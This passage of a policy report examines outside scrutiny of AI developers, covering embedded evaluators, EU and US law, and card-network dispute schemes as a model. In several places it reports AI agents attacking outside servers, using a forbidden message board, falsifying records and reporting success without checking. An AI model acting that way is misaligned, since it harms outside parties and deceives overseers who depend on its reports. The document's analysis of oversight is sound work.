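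They would also require the developer to give evaluators any further information they requested, unless it had a specific reason to refuse and told them what it was. Under Transluce's agreement, OpenAI decides whether to provide such information without having to give a reason. The developer could still redact sensitive information, but the evaluators would control the report and say whether a redaction affected its conclusions. The developer would then publish a plan stating which recommendations it would follow.

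Continuous assessment is the most demanding of these proposals, and the events at OpenAI explain its appeal. A visit in March may reveal little about the monitoring systems and permissions in use in July. Evaluators who already knew the systems and had signed the necessary agreements could also start work within hours of an incident. The Hugging Face team had six days, and in that time it had to learn how OpenAI's data had been put together and ask for a fuller set of transcripts.

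METR's exercise in March tested agent monitoring, and the November pilots look at alignment. But Charnock and colleagues knew of nobody who had yet tried to independently assess the restrictions placed on internal agents, which are the controls most relevant to an attack like the one in July. Developers may be especially reluctant to show these controls to outsiders, because a detailed description would help anyone who wanted to defeat them. Finding a way to inspect the controls without leaking their details is partly a technical problem.

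Evaluators have begun to write their own standards. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators organise each assessment around the developer's safety claims and try to confirm or disprove them. It warns that an assessment may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. The AI Evaluator Forum has published AEF-1, a standard for the minimum conditions under which evaluators should work. Transluce will use AEF-1 in its final report to document the conditions it worked under. If other evaluators did the same, readers could compare assessments without piecing together the terms of each from announcements and newspaper interviews.

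### Can an invited evaluator be independent?

METR took no payment for the Hugging Face investigation, in line with its usual policy, and Transluce is taking none for its pilot. OpenAI says it offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and that payment never depends on the result. Refusing money removes an obvious conflict of interest, but OpenAI still supplies Transluce's computing power, equipment and workspace. Transluce also hopes to return for a larger assessment in early 2027, which gives it some reason to soften its criticism.

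Goodfire's findings, by contrast, are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve their models. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report in *The Information* that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire refused. Goodfire may well make OpenAI's models safer, which could do more good than a critical report. But a regulator or customer should probably not count its work as an independent check.

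An outside evaluator who hopes for a job at the AI developer might soften her findings. Bank supervisors have long dealt with a similar problem, and in the US some senior examiners have to wait a year before they can accept paid work from a bank they supervised. Charnock and colleagues suggest a waiting period before an AI evaluator could join one of the developer's competitors, mainly to protect trade secrets. A wait before joining the developer itself would do more to protect the evaluator's independence.

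Companies also take a legal risk when they let evaluators in, because the evaluators' notes could end up as evidence in court. An American court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. To make assessments more acceptable, Charnock and colleagues mention that agreements could let developers withdraw before evaluators publish. This might persuade a nervous company to begin, but it would also let the company leave when the findings were bad, so the published reports would make the industry look safer than it is. It would be less harmful to let a company withdraw only if the evaluators could announce that it had done so.

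Few organisations are qualified to evaluate AI models, which makes independence harder still. Staff who spend four months at OpenAI cannot test models elsewhere during that time. Developers therefore choose from a small group of evaluators, who depend on the same few companies for access. An evaluator who publishes something embarrassing can also lose the access needed to investigate further, unless a law requires an audit, as one in Illinois does every year for large developers.

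### Would they find the stranger's order?

An evaluator embedded at the developer would almost certainly not see the conversation in which the bank's assistant cancelled the wrong order, because AWS ran the model and the developer never received a copy. The evaluator would probably not have seen it even if the bank had bought directly from OpenAI, because the November assessments concentrate on training and internal use. An evaluator studying whether agents had tried to disable a monitor would have no reason to open a bank's conversations.

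Assessments could also cover public use. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators could run other models over large numbers of transcripts, from inside or outside the company, and have people read a small sample. If forty banks had bought the same model directly from its developer, this analysis might reveal that the model kept swapping digits in order numbers. It would also let a new group of outsiders analyse the conversations of people who had never heard of them.

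Evaluators could find out why the assistant had told the customer that all was well, even without reading any customer's conversation. The model might have learned to report success without checking because its training rewarded it for saying that a task was finished. An evaluator who could examine the training tasks and compare checkpoints might see this habit develop. A bank could not do that with an API account, and standard audit clauses would not give it the right to try. It would have to hope that someone had asked the question, that the developer had allowed an answer, and that the answer had not been redacted.

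## What access can regulators and vetted researchers demand?

An evaluator invited by a developer has to accept the developer's terms, but a public authority can set its own if a law allows it. In the EU, some authorities can now demand a developer's documents, test its models and take them off the market, whereas American states have mostly asked for reports.

| Law | Who can demand something | What they can demand | How fast | Can they stop a model? |
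|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | National authorities | Documents, data and, as a last resort, source code | The authority decides | Yes |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | European Commission | Information and access to the model | The Commission decides | Yes |
| EU Digital Services Act | Commission, national coordinators, approved researchers | Data, explanations of algorithms, a yearly audit | Several months for researchers | Only in extreme cases, through a court |
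| California, SB 53 | State emergency office | Incident reports and summaries of risk assessments | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 | An auditor the developer hires | Evidence that the developer complies | Once a year | Not through the audit |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | A new state office | Incident reports | 72 hours | No |

### When a bank's loan system looks unfair

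Suppose the bank in the coat example builds a system on the same model to assess loan applicants, and the bank's supervisor suspects that the system treats one group unfairly. The supervisor does not have to prove harm before using Article 74 of the AI Act, which gives it full access to the documentation and to the data the bank used to train and test the system, as far as its work requires. It can also ask for remote access through an API.

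Source code is harder to get. The supervisor must give reasons and show that it needs the code to judge whether the system complies. It must also have exhausted the tests it can run with documents and data, or found them insufficient.

Under Article 79, the supervisor can order the bank to fix or withdraw the system if it finds that the system breaks the rules and endangers people's health, safety or rights. The bank normally has at most 15 working days to comply. If it does nothing, the supervisor can provisionally ban the system.

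If a bank's supervisor needs information about an underlying model that belongs to another company, it can ask the Commission's AI Office to obtain it. The office has 30 days to pass on whatever it considers relevant. This gives the supervisor a way to get information from the developer that the bank's contract may not provide.

These powers will matter little for loan systems until the high-risk rules apply in December 2027, and many countries are not ready to use them. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which authority would be their point of contact (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The deadline was August 2025.

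### What the Commission can demand from a developer

The Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models, such as Claude and GPT, since 2 August 2026. It can use them in stages.

Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can demand the documents that the Act requires developers to keep, and any other information it needs to check compliance. The request must state its purpose and a deadline. Under Article 92, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a developer's model if that information is insufficient, or to investigate a "systemic risk", meaning a large-scale danger from the most capable models. It can demand access through an API or by other means, including the source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. A panel of scientists that advises the Commission can prompt an evaluation by issuing an alert.

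Article 93 lets the Commission require a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission normally holds a structured dialogue first, in which the developer can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. Developers risk fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing access or giving a misleading answer can lead to a fine even if the model turns out to be harmless.

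Outsiders can also start the process through channels the Commission has opened for complaints from the public, for whistleblowers, and for companies that build products on someone else's model. The bank could use the channel for companies if the developer had failed to supply the technical documentation that the Act requires. A complaint that the model had swapped two digits would probably fail, because the Act does not require general-purpose models to be accurate.

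### Has the Commission used its powers?

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Commission had asked developers how they protect models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor a model's use after release. More than 30 companies also received questions about copyright.

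This first round went mainly to companies that were not already talking to the AI Office. OpenAI and Anthropic received requests later, after the office found the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to a mid-October Euronews report relayed by Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The office asked about the attack on Hugging Face and about an Anthropic model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In early December, the Commission was planning to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly within the month, according to an American report relayed by Yicai's *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查* (2026).

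The Commission has used Article 91, but by early December it had not announced any compulsory evaluations, orders to restrict a model or fines. The EU's cybersecurity agency has been testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra since September, so public bodies can sometimes get access without an order. The threat of an order may help. On 11 September, a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said publicly that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

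The formal process has been slower than access by invitation. METR and Redwood Research had finished their six days at OpenAI before the AI Office made its October requests. But the Commission can keep asking questions after a developer has lost patience, and OpenAI cannot limit it to seven.

### Does the law cover a model in testing?

*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to these incidents. The Act's duties for general-purpose models begin when a developer places a model on the EU market. Its preamble suggests that a model used only for internal work can be exempt if the work is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights in the EU. An unreleased model that breaks into another company's servers during a test is hard to classify because it is not on sale but has clearly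 affected someone outside the developer.

The scope of the duty to report incidents is also uncertain. Developers of models with systemic risk must report "serious incidents" to the AI Office without undue delay. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that this duty covered the attack on Hugging Face but may not cover future incidents. OpenAI reported that its agents had used an Austrian wiki as a message board, but a Commission spokesman confirmed to Euractiv that the company had filed no formal report about their attack in May on RubyGems, a library of software for programmers (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The article adds that the Act is unclear about how severe an incident must be to require a report. Developers make this judgement about their own incidents, which gives them a reason to set the threshold high.

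### The evaluators that Europe's code requires

Developers can show that they meet the Act's duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025. Developers that sign the safety chapter must "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations" (from its appendix, quoted in Charnock et al.).

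The code lets a developer go without outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. The second is when it looked early enough and found nobody qualified, though it must then take the extra uncertainty into account. The second exception could become important because so few evaluators are available.

After release, signatories must also give a sufficient number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, its hidden reasoning, if any, and a version with the fewest safeguards. They promise not to sue evaluators or close their accounts for testing the model and publishing the results, as long as the evaluators follow rules on user data, public safety and the disclosure of flaws. American researchers have asked for much the same safe harbour since 2024. But signatories set the criteria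 for applicants, so a researcher they turn down has no direct right to access.

The code also sets deadlines for the first report of a serious incident. A developer has two days if its model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

### A researcher applies for data

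Under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, approved researchers can get unpublished data from very large online platforms and search engines to study systemic risks, such as threats to elections, public health or fundamental rights. The AI Act doesn't give researchers this right. Article 40 applies to services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the Commission has formally designated them.

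A political scientist at a Dutch university might suspect that a large search engine's AI answers give voters the wrong voting rules. To check, she could request a sample of election questions and the answers people received, with names removed. She would apply through an EU website to the digital services coordinator in the country where the company has its European base, often Ireland.

The researcher must show that she belongs to a research organisation, has no commercial interest in the work and can keep the data secure. She must also disclose her funding, explain why she needs each kind of data and promise to make her results available to the public for free. The coordinator has 80 working days to decide. If it approves the application, it sends the company a formal request, and the company has 15 days to ask for changes. The company can argue only that it doesn't have the data, or that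 access would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets, and it must propose an alternative. The coordinator then has 15 days to decide whether to change the request.

If she applied at the beginning of February, she might get approval at the end of May, and an objection could delay the final decision until late June. She would then have to wait for the data, so she might be able to explain what went wrong in a May election, but it would be far too late to correct it.

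Researchers can get a platform's public data faster, without going through a coordinator. That helps with social media posts, but chatbot conversations are usually private.

Companies have resisted even requests for public data. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access, two years after opening its investigation. The Commission can therefore fine a company that keeps researchers out, but the decision may come too late to help the researchers who wanted the data.

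### Which AI services does the Digital Services Act cover?

The Act covers AI features inside designated services, such as the answers at the top of a Google search or the chatbot Grok on X. In January 2026, the Commission opened an investigation into how X had deployed Grok and ordered the company to keep its documents about the chatbot until the end of the year.

A standalone chatbot is harder to classify, because the Act covers search engines and platforms that spread users' content to the public, and a chatbot may be neither. But ChatGPT can search the web. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of that feature in the six months to September 2025, well above the threshold, and the Commission began to assess whether to designate it. Neither the bank's assistant nor the API through which the bank buys its model comes close to qualifying, so no researcher could use this law to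 study wrong cancellations at forty banks.

Under Article 37, designated companies must also pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor can demand access to relevant data and premises. If the auditor's opinion isn't wholly positive, the company has a month to say how it will carry out the recommendations or why it won't. Under Article 72, the Commission can order a company to provide access to its databases and algorithms and explain them, and can appoint outside experts to help. It can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. It can have a service temporarily blocked only through a national coordinator and a court, and only after a persistent breach has caused serious harm and involved a crime that threatens people's lives or safety.

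### Why California did not require a report on Hugging Face

American rules rely more on what developers write about themselves. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes signs of a consensus on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks, which explain how they manage severe risks. California's SB 53 has required this of large developers since January 2026. They must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

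The attack on Hugging Face did not trigger that duty, as Goyal and colleagues point out. The law defines four kinds of critical incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this causes death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

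A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The attack killed or injured nobody, and nobody has estimated the damage at close to a billion dollars. The fourth definition comes closest to covering it, because the agents used a forbidden message board and falsified some records. But that definition excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit deception, and it also requires evidence of increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI could say that the agents were in a hacking test and were trying to fool an automatic scorer.

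A law that required a report whenever a model gained unauthorised access to somebody else's computer would have covered the attack without making the developer estimate how close it came to a catastrophe.

SB 53 gives Californian officials no right to inspect a developer's systems or withdraw a model, so even a report would not have given them access to OpenAI's systems. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation, which is very little for a company of OpenAI's size.

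### Audits in Illinois and reports in New York

Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit whether they comply with the law's section on safety frameworks. Developers write their own frameworks, so a developer that promised little could pass easily. But the auditor could catch a developer that promised to test every model before internal use and didn't, a failure that nobody outside the company could otherwise discover.

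An audit requirement also leaves open how deep the auditor must go. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice. At the second, auditors see more unpublished information and rely less on the company's word. The top two levels are not yet feasible, and only the fourth would let auditors rule out serious deception by the company. If a law doesn't specify a level, a developer can comply with the cheapest audit that qualifies.

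New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers amended it to follow California's law closely, but developers will have 72 hours to report an incident instead of California's 15 days. The shorter deadline will help only if the events that worry people count as incidents. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers, and penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

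### What Washington requires now

The federal government has stated obligations for AI companies that it has not put into law. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through a State Department website during testing. The White House's AI task force then said that all AI companies are obliged to disclose and fix such incidents, but it named no penalty for noncompliance (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*).

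Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have also agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by 31 December. The agreement is voluntary and sets no date by which the auditors must finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*), so a company could keep its promise just by signing a contract by the deadline.

Three bills in Congress would create binding powers. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 4 December 2026).

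| Bill | Who would test models | How the government could stop one | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Block its release, or issue an emergency order to halt | Discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Refuse the approval that every advanced model would need before release | Introduced by Senator Adam Schiff |
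| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Block a dangerous model, though the bill sets no binding federal safety standards | Revised version from Representative Lori Trahan |

The SAFE AI Act would give an authority the most direct view of models, because its own staff would test them even before a company used them internally. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against outsiders, which could help Hugging Face and perhaps the stranger who lost his coat. The emergency orders would be available almost immediately, but most other measures would start after 18 months.

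None of these bills is likely to become law soon in its present form. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bills not enacted by then will expire. Their sponsors would have to reintroduce them in the next Congress, which Democrats will control.

### Can an American inspector simply walk in?

Any American law that let officials inspect an AI company on demand would have to satisfy the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. The Supreme Court dealt with a similar power in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). Los Angeles required hotels to keep guest records and show them to any police officer who asked. A hotel keeper who refused could be jailed for up to six months.

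The Court struck down the inspection rule by five votes to four. It held that the city had to offer a hotel keeper a chance for "precompliance review" before punishing him for refusing an inspection. In that review, a neutral decision-maker considers whether the demand is lawful. The review need not be a full trial. An officer could issue an administrative subpoena, a written demand that needs no judge's approval in advance, and the hotel keeper could ask a judge to cancel it. If the officer suspected that someone would alter the records, he could guard them until the judge decided. The Court did not change the duty to keep records.

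This suggests that Congress could require AI developers to keep logs and hand them over in response to a subpoena that the developers could challenge. Courts would probably strike down a law that let an official demand any log on the spot and punished a developer for refusing.

The Court accepts inspections without such review in "closely regulated" industries, but it had recognised only four: selling alcohol, dealing in firearms, mining and running a car scrapyard. Hotels did not qualify, although they need licences and must follow many rules. A licensing system such as the MONITOR Act's would strengthen the argument that AI belongs on the list. But the majority warned against applying the exception so widely that it becomes the rule, so Congress would be wise to write a quick review into the law.

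A law that requires regular reports is legally safer. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the US Supreme Court let the government require banks to report large cash transactions even when it did not suspect a particular customer.

### Should authorities have access all the time?

With standing access, an authority could look at agreed systems or records whenever it wanted, without first giving a reason for suspicion. The main argument for it is that an authority can't ask about an incident it doesn't know about. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped write the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the attack on Hugging Face from a company's blog post. The attack on RubyGems took place in May, and researchers made it public in September.

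Standing access would also save time after an incident, as continuous embedded assessments would. Such access is ordinary in other fields. Brundage and colleagues observe that AI faces less rigorous outside scrutiny than food supplies or company accounts.

One objection is that few governments have the staff to use such access. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that a requirement to test models before release would be limited by the capacity of CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre. An authority that received every alert from every developer's monitoring system but could read only a few might give the public false confidence. Partly for this reason, Brundage and colleagues would rely largely on private auditors. But the institute points out that there are only about five leading developers, so government assessors might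 be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch. That seems right for assessing the models, but the same approach would not work for the thousands of businesses that deploy them.

Another objection is that officials who don't have to give reasons for their demands could search people's conversations for purposes unrelated to AI safety. An authority that has to give reasons must decide what it suspects, and a court can check whether its demand goes too far. A permanent connection to a developer's systems would also give thieves another way in.

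These objections are strongest for customers' conversations and weakest for records of how a developer's own agents behave. A law could give the authority continuous access to incident reports, test results and alerts about internal agents, but require it to submit a request, with reasons and open to review, before reading anything a customer had written. Continuous access could have alerted officials to the attack on Hugging Face, if OpenAI's monitors had noticed it. The bank's conversations would stay private until the authority had a specific reason to request them.

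## How do card networks police companies they do not own, and would it work for AI?

Visa and Mastercard police shops through contracts that every bank on their networks has signed. These contracts let them charge a shop's bank for suspicious payments, make the shop hire investigators after a data breach and, in bad cases, leave it unable to take cards at all. Neither company owns the shops that take its cards or the banks that issue them, and neither has a regulator's power to demand documents.

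### What happens when someone buys a coat

The customer in the coat example paid for her order by card on the shop's website. Her bank, which also runs the assistant, is called the issuing bank because it issued her card. The shop has an acquiring bank, or acquirer, which signs up merchants and collects their card payments. Suppose the card is a Visa, so Visa's network connects the two banks.

1. The shop's website sends the card details and the price to the acquirer.
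2. The acquirer adds the shop's identity and line of business and passes the request to Visa.
3. Visa's computers score the payment for risk by comparing it with patterns across the network. They send the request and the score to the issuing bank.
4. The issuing bank checks her account, considers the score along with what it knows about her, and approves or declines the payment.
5. The answer goes back the same way, and the shop accepts or refuses the order.

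This takes a second or two, and the banks settle the money later.

The issuing bank normally decides whether to approve a payment, but other parties can also stop it. The shop can refuse an order it distrusts, and the acquirer can stop a request before it reaches the network. Visa can also decline a payment, for example when it decides on behalf of a bank whose computers are down. Visa's *Agentic Commerce* (2025) reports that Visa blocks more than 500 fraudulent transactions a minute, or over 260 million a year. It does this knowing the card, the shop, the time and the price, but usually not what the customer bought.

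### When a payment turns out to be bad

Risk scores are guesses, and the network finds out later which were wrong. If a cardholder tells her bank that she did not make a payment, the bank sends Visa a fraud report. It may also open a dispute, which takes the money back from the acquirer, who normally recovers it from the merchant. Cardholders can also dispute payments they did make if the goods never came or a refund is missing. They often have about 120 days to file a dispute, and the merchant can contest it with evidence such as a delivery receipt.

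Some of these reports are false, because people also dispute purchases they made and regret. But the reports arrive in large numbers and in a standard form, from people who check their statements and can get money back.

The wrong cancellation could lead Visa to record a dispute against the wrong company. The shop would refund the stranger, so he would have no payment to dispute. The customer would not receive her refund and might then dispute the payment for her own coat. Her bank would file that dispute against the shop, although the bank's own assistant had caused the problem.

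### Visa's monthly count

Visa uses fraud reports and disputes to find merchants with too many bad payments, and acquirers that tolerate them. Under its Acquirer Monitoring Program, it calculates a ratio each month:

ratio = (fraud reports + disputes) / settled transactions

The ratio covers only payments made without the physical card, such as online purchases. It is based on the number of payments, not their value, so a disputed €5 download counts as much as a disputed €5,000 watch. The table gives Visa's thresholds for the US, Canada, Europe and Asia-Pacific, with the fees listed by the payment company Checkout.com in *Update to the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program (VAMP)*.

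| Who | Ratio | Minimum reports and disputes in a month | Fee for each one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquirer, "above standard" | 0.50% or more, but below 0.70% | 1,500 | $4 |
| Acquirer, "excessive" | 0.70% or more | 1,500 | $8, where the merchant's own ratio is at least 0.50% |
| Merchant, "excessive" | 1.50% or more | 1,500 | $8 |

Visa applies the merchant threshold only when the acquirer is below both acquirer thresholds. In a region that includes the Middle East and Africa, the merchant threshold is 2.20%, but 150 reports and disputes are enough if they total at least $75,000.

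The program replaced five older ones in April 2025, and Visa began charging fees that October. In April 2026 Visa cut the merchant threshold in most regions from 2.20% to 1.50%. Checkout.com's *What are the thresholds for disputes and fraud* still gave the same figures in July 2026.

Suppose an acquirer handles 1,000,000 online payments in a month and receives 3,000 reports and disputes. Its ratio is 0.30%, below 0.50%. It is also below the 0.40% at which Visa sends acquirers an early warning without a fee, according to PayPal's *Fall 2025 Release Guide*. However, one of its merchants has 1,600 of those reports and disputes on 100,000 payments. The merchant's ratio is 1.60%, above the 1.50% threshold, and its count is above the minimum of 1,500. At $8 each, the fees for the month would be $12,800. Visa allows a grace period the first time a merchant exceeds the threshold in any 12 months,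 so the fees start only if it happens again.

The acquirer's other merchants have 1,400 reports and disputes on 900,000 payments, or about 0.16%. Without a separate threshold for merchants, one bad shop could go unnoticed among many good ones. A small bad shop can still stay out of the program because the merchant threshold includes a minimum number of reports. A merchant with 400 reports on 2,000 payments has a ratio of 20%, but 400 is below that minimum. Its acquirer still has some reason to act, since those 400 reports count towards the acquirer's own ratio.

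Visa's contract is with the acquirer, not the merchant, so it charges the acquirer. The acquirer may pass the fee on to the merchant responsible, as TabaPay's *The Next Phase of Visa's VAMP initiative* explains. It can also demand better fraud checks or drop the merchant. Visa doesn't need to inspect millions of merchants itself, because the fees give a much smaller number of acquirers a financial reason to watch them.

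Merchants complain that the ratio counts some thefts twice. When a thief uses a stolen card, the issuing bank may send a fraud report and also open a dispute, and both enter the ratio. The 1,600 in the example could come from only 800 bad payments, or 0.8% of the merchant's total. Checkout.com reports that when Visa added fraud disputes to the ratio, it raised the thresholds to allow for this, increased the minimum count from 1,000 to 1,500 and lowered the fees. Visa also leaves out disputes that the merchant settles early, so a merchant close to the threshold has a reason to refund customers it believes are lying.

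It is hard to say how much fraud the program prevents. Before the program began, Visa (2024) forecast that it could address more than $2.5 billion in losses, four times as much as the earlier programs.

### Standards, investigators and a list of dropped merchants

The networks also try to prevent theft of card data. They jointly created the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, which sets rules for how businesses protect card numbers, control who can see them and keep logs. Every merchant that handles card data has to meet the standard. The largest need a yearly assessment, usually by an approved outside firm, while most small ones assess themselves with a questionnaire.

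If criminals seem to have stolen card data from a merchant, a network can require the merchant to hire a forensic investigator from an approved list. The merchant pays, but it can't use the firm that assessed its security, and the investigator reports to the networks and the acquirer as well as to the merchant. A merchant agrees to admit investigators when it starts taking cards, before there is any breach it might want to hide, whereas OpenAI could have refused to admit the outsiders who investigated the attack on Hugging Face.

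Mastercard keeps a shared list, called MATCH, of merchants that acquirers have dropped. When an acquirer ends a merchant's contract for certain reasons, including fraud, too many disputes or a breach of the security standard, it has to add the merchant and its main owners to the list within days. Other acquirers must check the list before they sign up a merchant. An entry lasts five years. Acquirers may still accept a listed merchant, but many refuse and others charge more.

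A list like this can harm innocent people. One permitted reason for an entry is that somebody stole a merchant's identity to open an account, so the victim can be listed alongside thieves. Merchants also complain that they learn of an entry only when a new acquirer rejects them. Normally only the acquirer that made the entry can correct it, and that acquirer may not want to spend time on a customer it has dropped. Mastercard says that acquirers are responsible for the accuracy of their entries, and that each acquirer decides for itself whom to accept.

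The networks can put pressure on lawful businesses too. In July 2025, the online game shops Steam and Itch.io removed or hid many adult games after Collective Shout, an Australian campaign group, lobbied payment companies. Mastercard replied that it had not evaluated any game or required restrictions on the shops, and that it allowed all lawful purchases. Valve, which owns Steam, said that Mastercard had not spoken to it directly but that payment companies had cited a Mastercard rule against sales that could damage its brand. Both accounts can be true, because networks police merchants through acquirers, and an acquirer may ban more than the network asked for. This arrangement also makes it hard for a merchant to find out who made the decision.

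### What AI has and what it lacks

The card system relies on six features, and AI has parts of some of them.

| Feature | Card payments | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Central hub | The network carries messages between the two banks | Traffic goes separately to developers, clouds, resellers and private computers |
| Membership contracts | Banks accept common rules and impose them on merchants | Each supplier writes its own terms |
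| Standard messages | Common formats for payments, fraud reports and disputes | Some common field names for logs, but no standard report of a harmful action |
| Later labels of harm | Cardholders report bad payments through their banks | Scattered complaints, published research and reports of a few grave incidents |
| Agreed allocation of losses | Network rules settle which side pays for a bad payment | Each contract limits what its own parties can claim |
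| Threat of exclusion | An online shop without Visa or Mastercard may fail | One supplier can cut a customer off, but the customer can go to another |

The lack of a hub for AI is less of an obstacle than it looks, because a hub would not have to carry the traffic. Visa's ratio needs only three totals for each merchant. Forty banks could each report how many cancellations their assistants had made, how many customers had contested and which version of the model was involved. If each bank found 50 wrong cancellations in 100,000, it might put them down to chance. The hub would have reports of 2,000 across the forty banks, all from one version of one model, and could ask the developer for an explanation without reading any conversations.

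A harder problem is that those banks could not report errors nobody told them about. Cardholders get a statement that lists every payment, but neither the customer nor the stranger in the coat example got anything similar. Deployers could send their customers a statement of what an agent had done, such as "cancelled order 58214 on 3 November", with a button to contest it. People would probably contest these actions less often than they dispute payments, unless they got something for it.

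A ratio also suits harms that are common, small and reversible. Visa tolerates a merchant whose reports and disputes come to 1.4% of its payments, because the banks can move the money back. Nobody would accept that rate for a model that helped people make a biological weapon. The attack on Hugging Face would barely have changed a monthly ratio, though it was far more serious than thousands of wrong cancellations. The card networks' approach therefore fits the bank's assistant much better than the dangers that worry most AI safety researchers.

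Agreed rules on who pays for losses would improve the records as well as compensate people. When an issuing bank has confirmed a cardholder's identity with an extra check, such as a code sent to her phone, the cost of fraud usually moves from the merchant to the bank, so merchants have a reason to ask for the check. Similarly, a bank and an AI developer could agree that the developer pays if the model changed the order number and the bank pays if its own software did. Each would then want a log good enough to prove its case. What the stranger could claim would still depend on liability law.

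Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create something closer to a membership body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, reportedly modelled on FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). In September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight.

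FINRA is effective because American law requires most firms that trade securities for the public to belong to it, and a federal agency oversees it. A voluntary authority for AI would lack both, so a developer that disliked its rules could leave. To keep members, the authority could offer benefits they would not want to lose, such as cheaper insurance or access to large customers that insist on membership. Shops joined card networks without a legal requirement because shoppers already carried the cards.

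Exclusion would be difficult to enforce against deployers too. If Anthropic cut off a bank, the bank could use a model from OpenAI or Google, and a fraudster could download an open-weight model that no supplier can withdraw. Payment companies might find it easier to exclude agents that need to spend money. But an AI body with the power to exclude bad companies could also use it to keep out cheaper ones. Card networks' market power has already led to lawsuits. Merchants have fought Visa and Mastercard in court for decades over their fees, and the US Justice Department sued Visa in 2024 for allegedly monopolising debit card payments.

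Checks on companies when they apply to join may also become less reliable. Visa warns in *Agentic Commerce* that AI can now set up convincing websites and produce false company identities and compliance documents. Any body that vetted AI deployers by their paperwork would face the same problem.

### When AI companies warn one another

The nearest counterpart to the card networks' shared intelligence is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 the members agreed to share information about flaws in models, such as new jailbreaks; threats, such as attempts to steal or manipulate a model; and dangerous capabilities, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

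Sharing is voluntary, and recipients may use what they learn only for safety and security. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. They have also used the shared information to develop test data and guidance on requests that could be harmless or harmful. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) says the first year led to concrete improvements at member companies, but it does not give the number of warnings or an example of an attack that one prevented. The agreement is also deliberately narrow, and would not cover a bank's wrong cancellations.

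Distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, shows why companies might need each other's warnings. American developers accuse Chinese rivals of doing it on a huge scale without permission. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), by the NSA, CISA and FBI, describes campaigns that spread requests over several providers so that no single one detects them, using software that automatically switches to another route when one closes.

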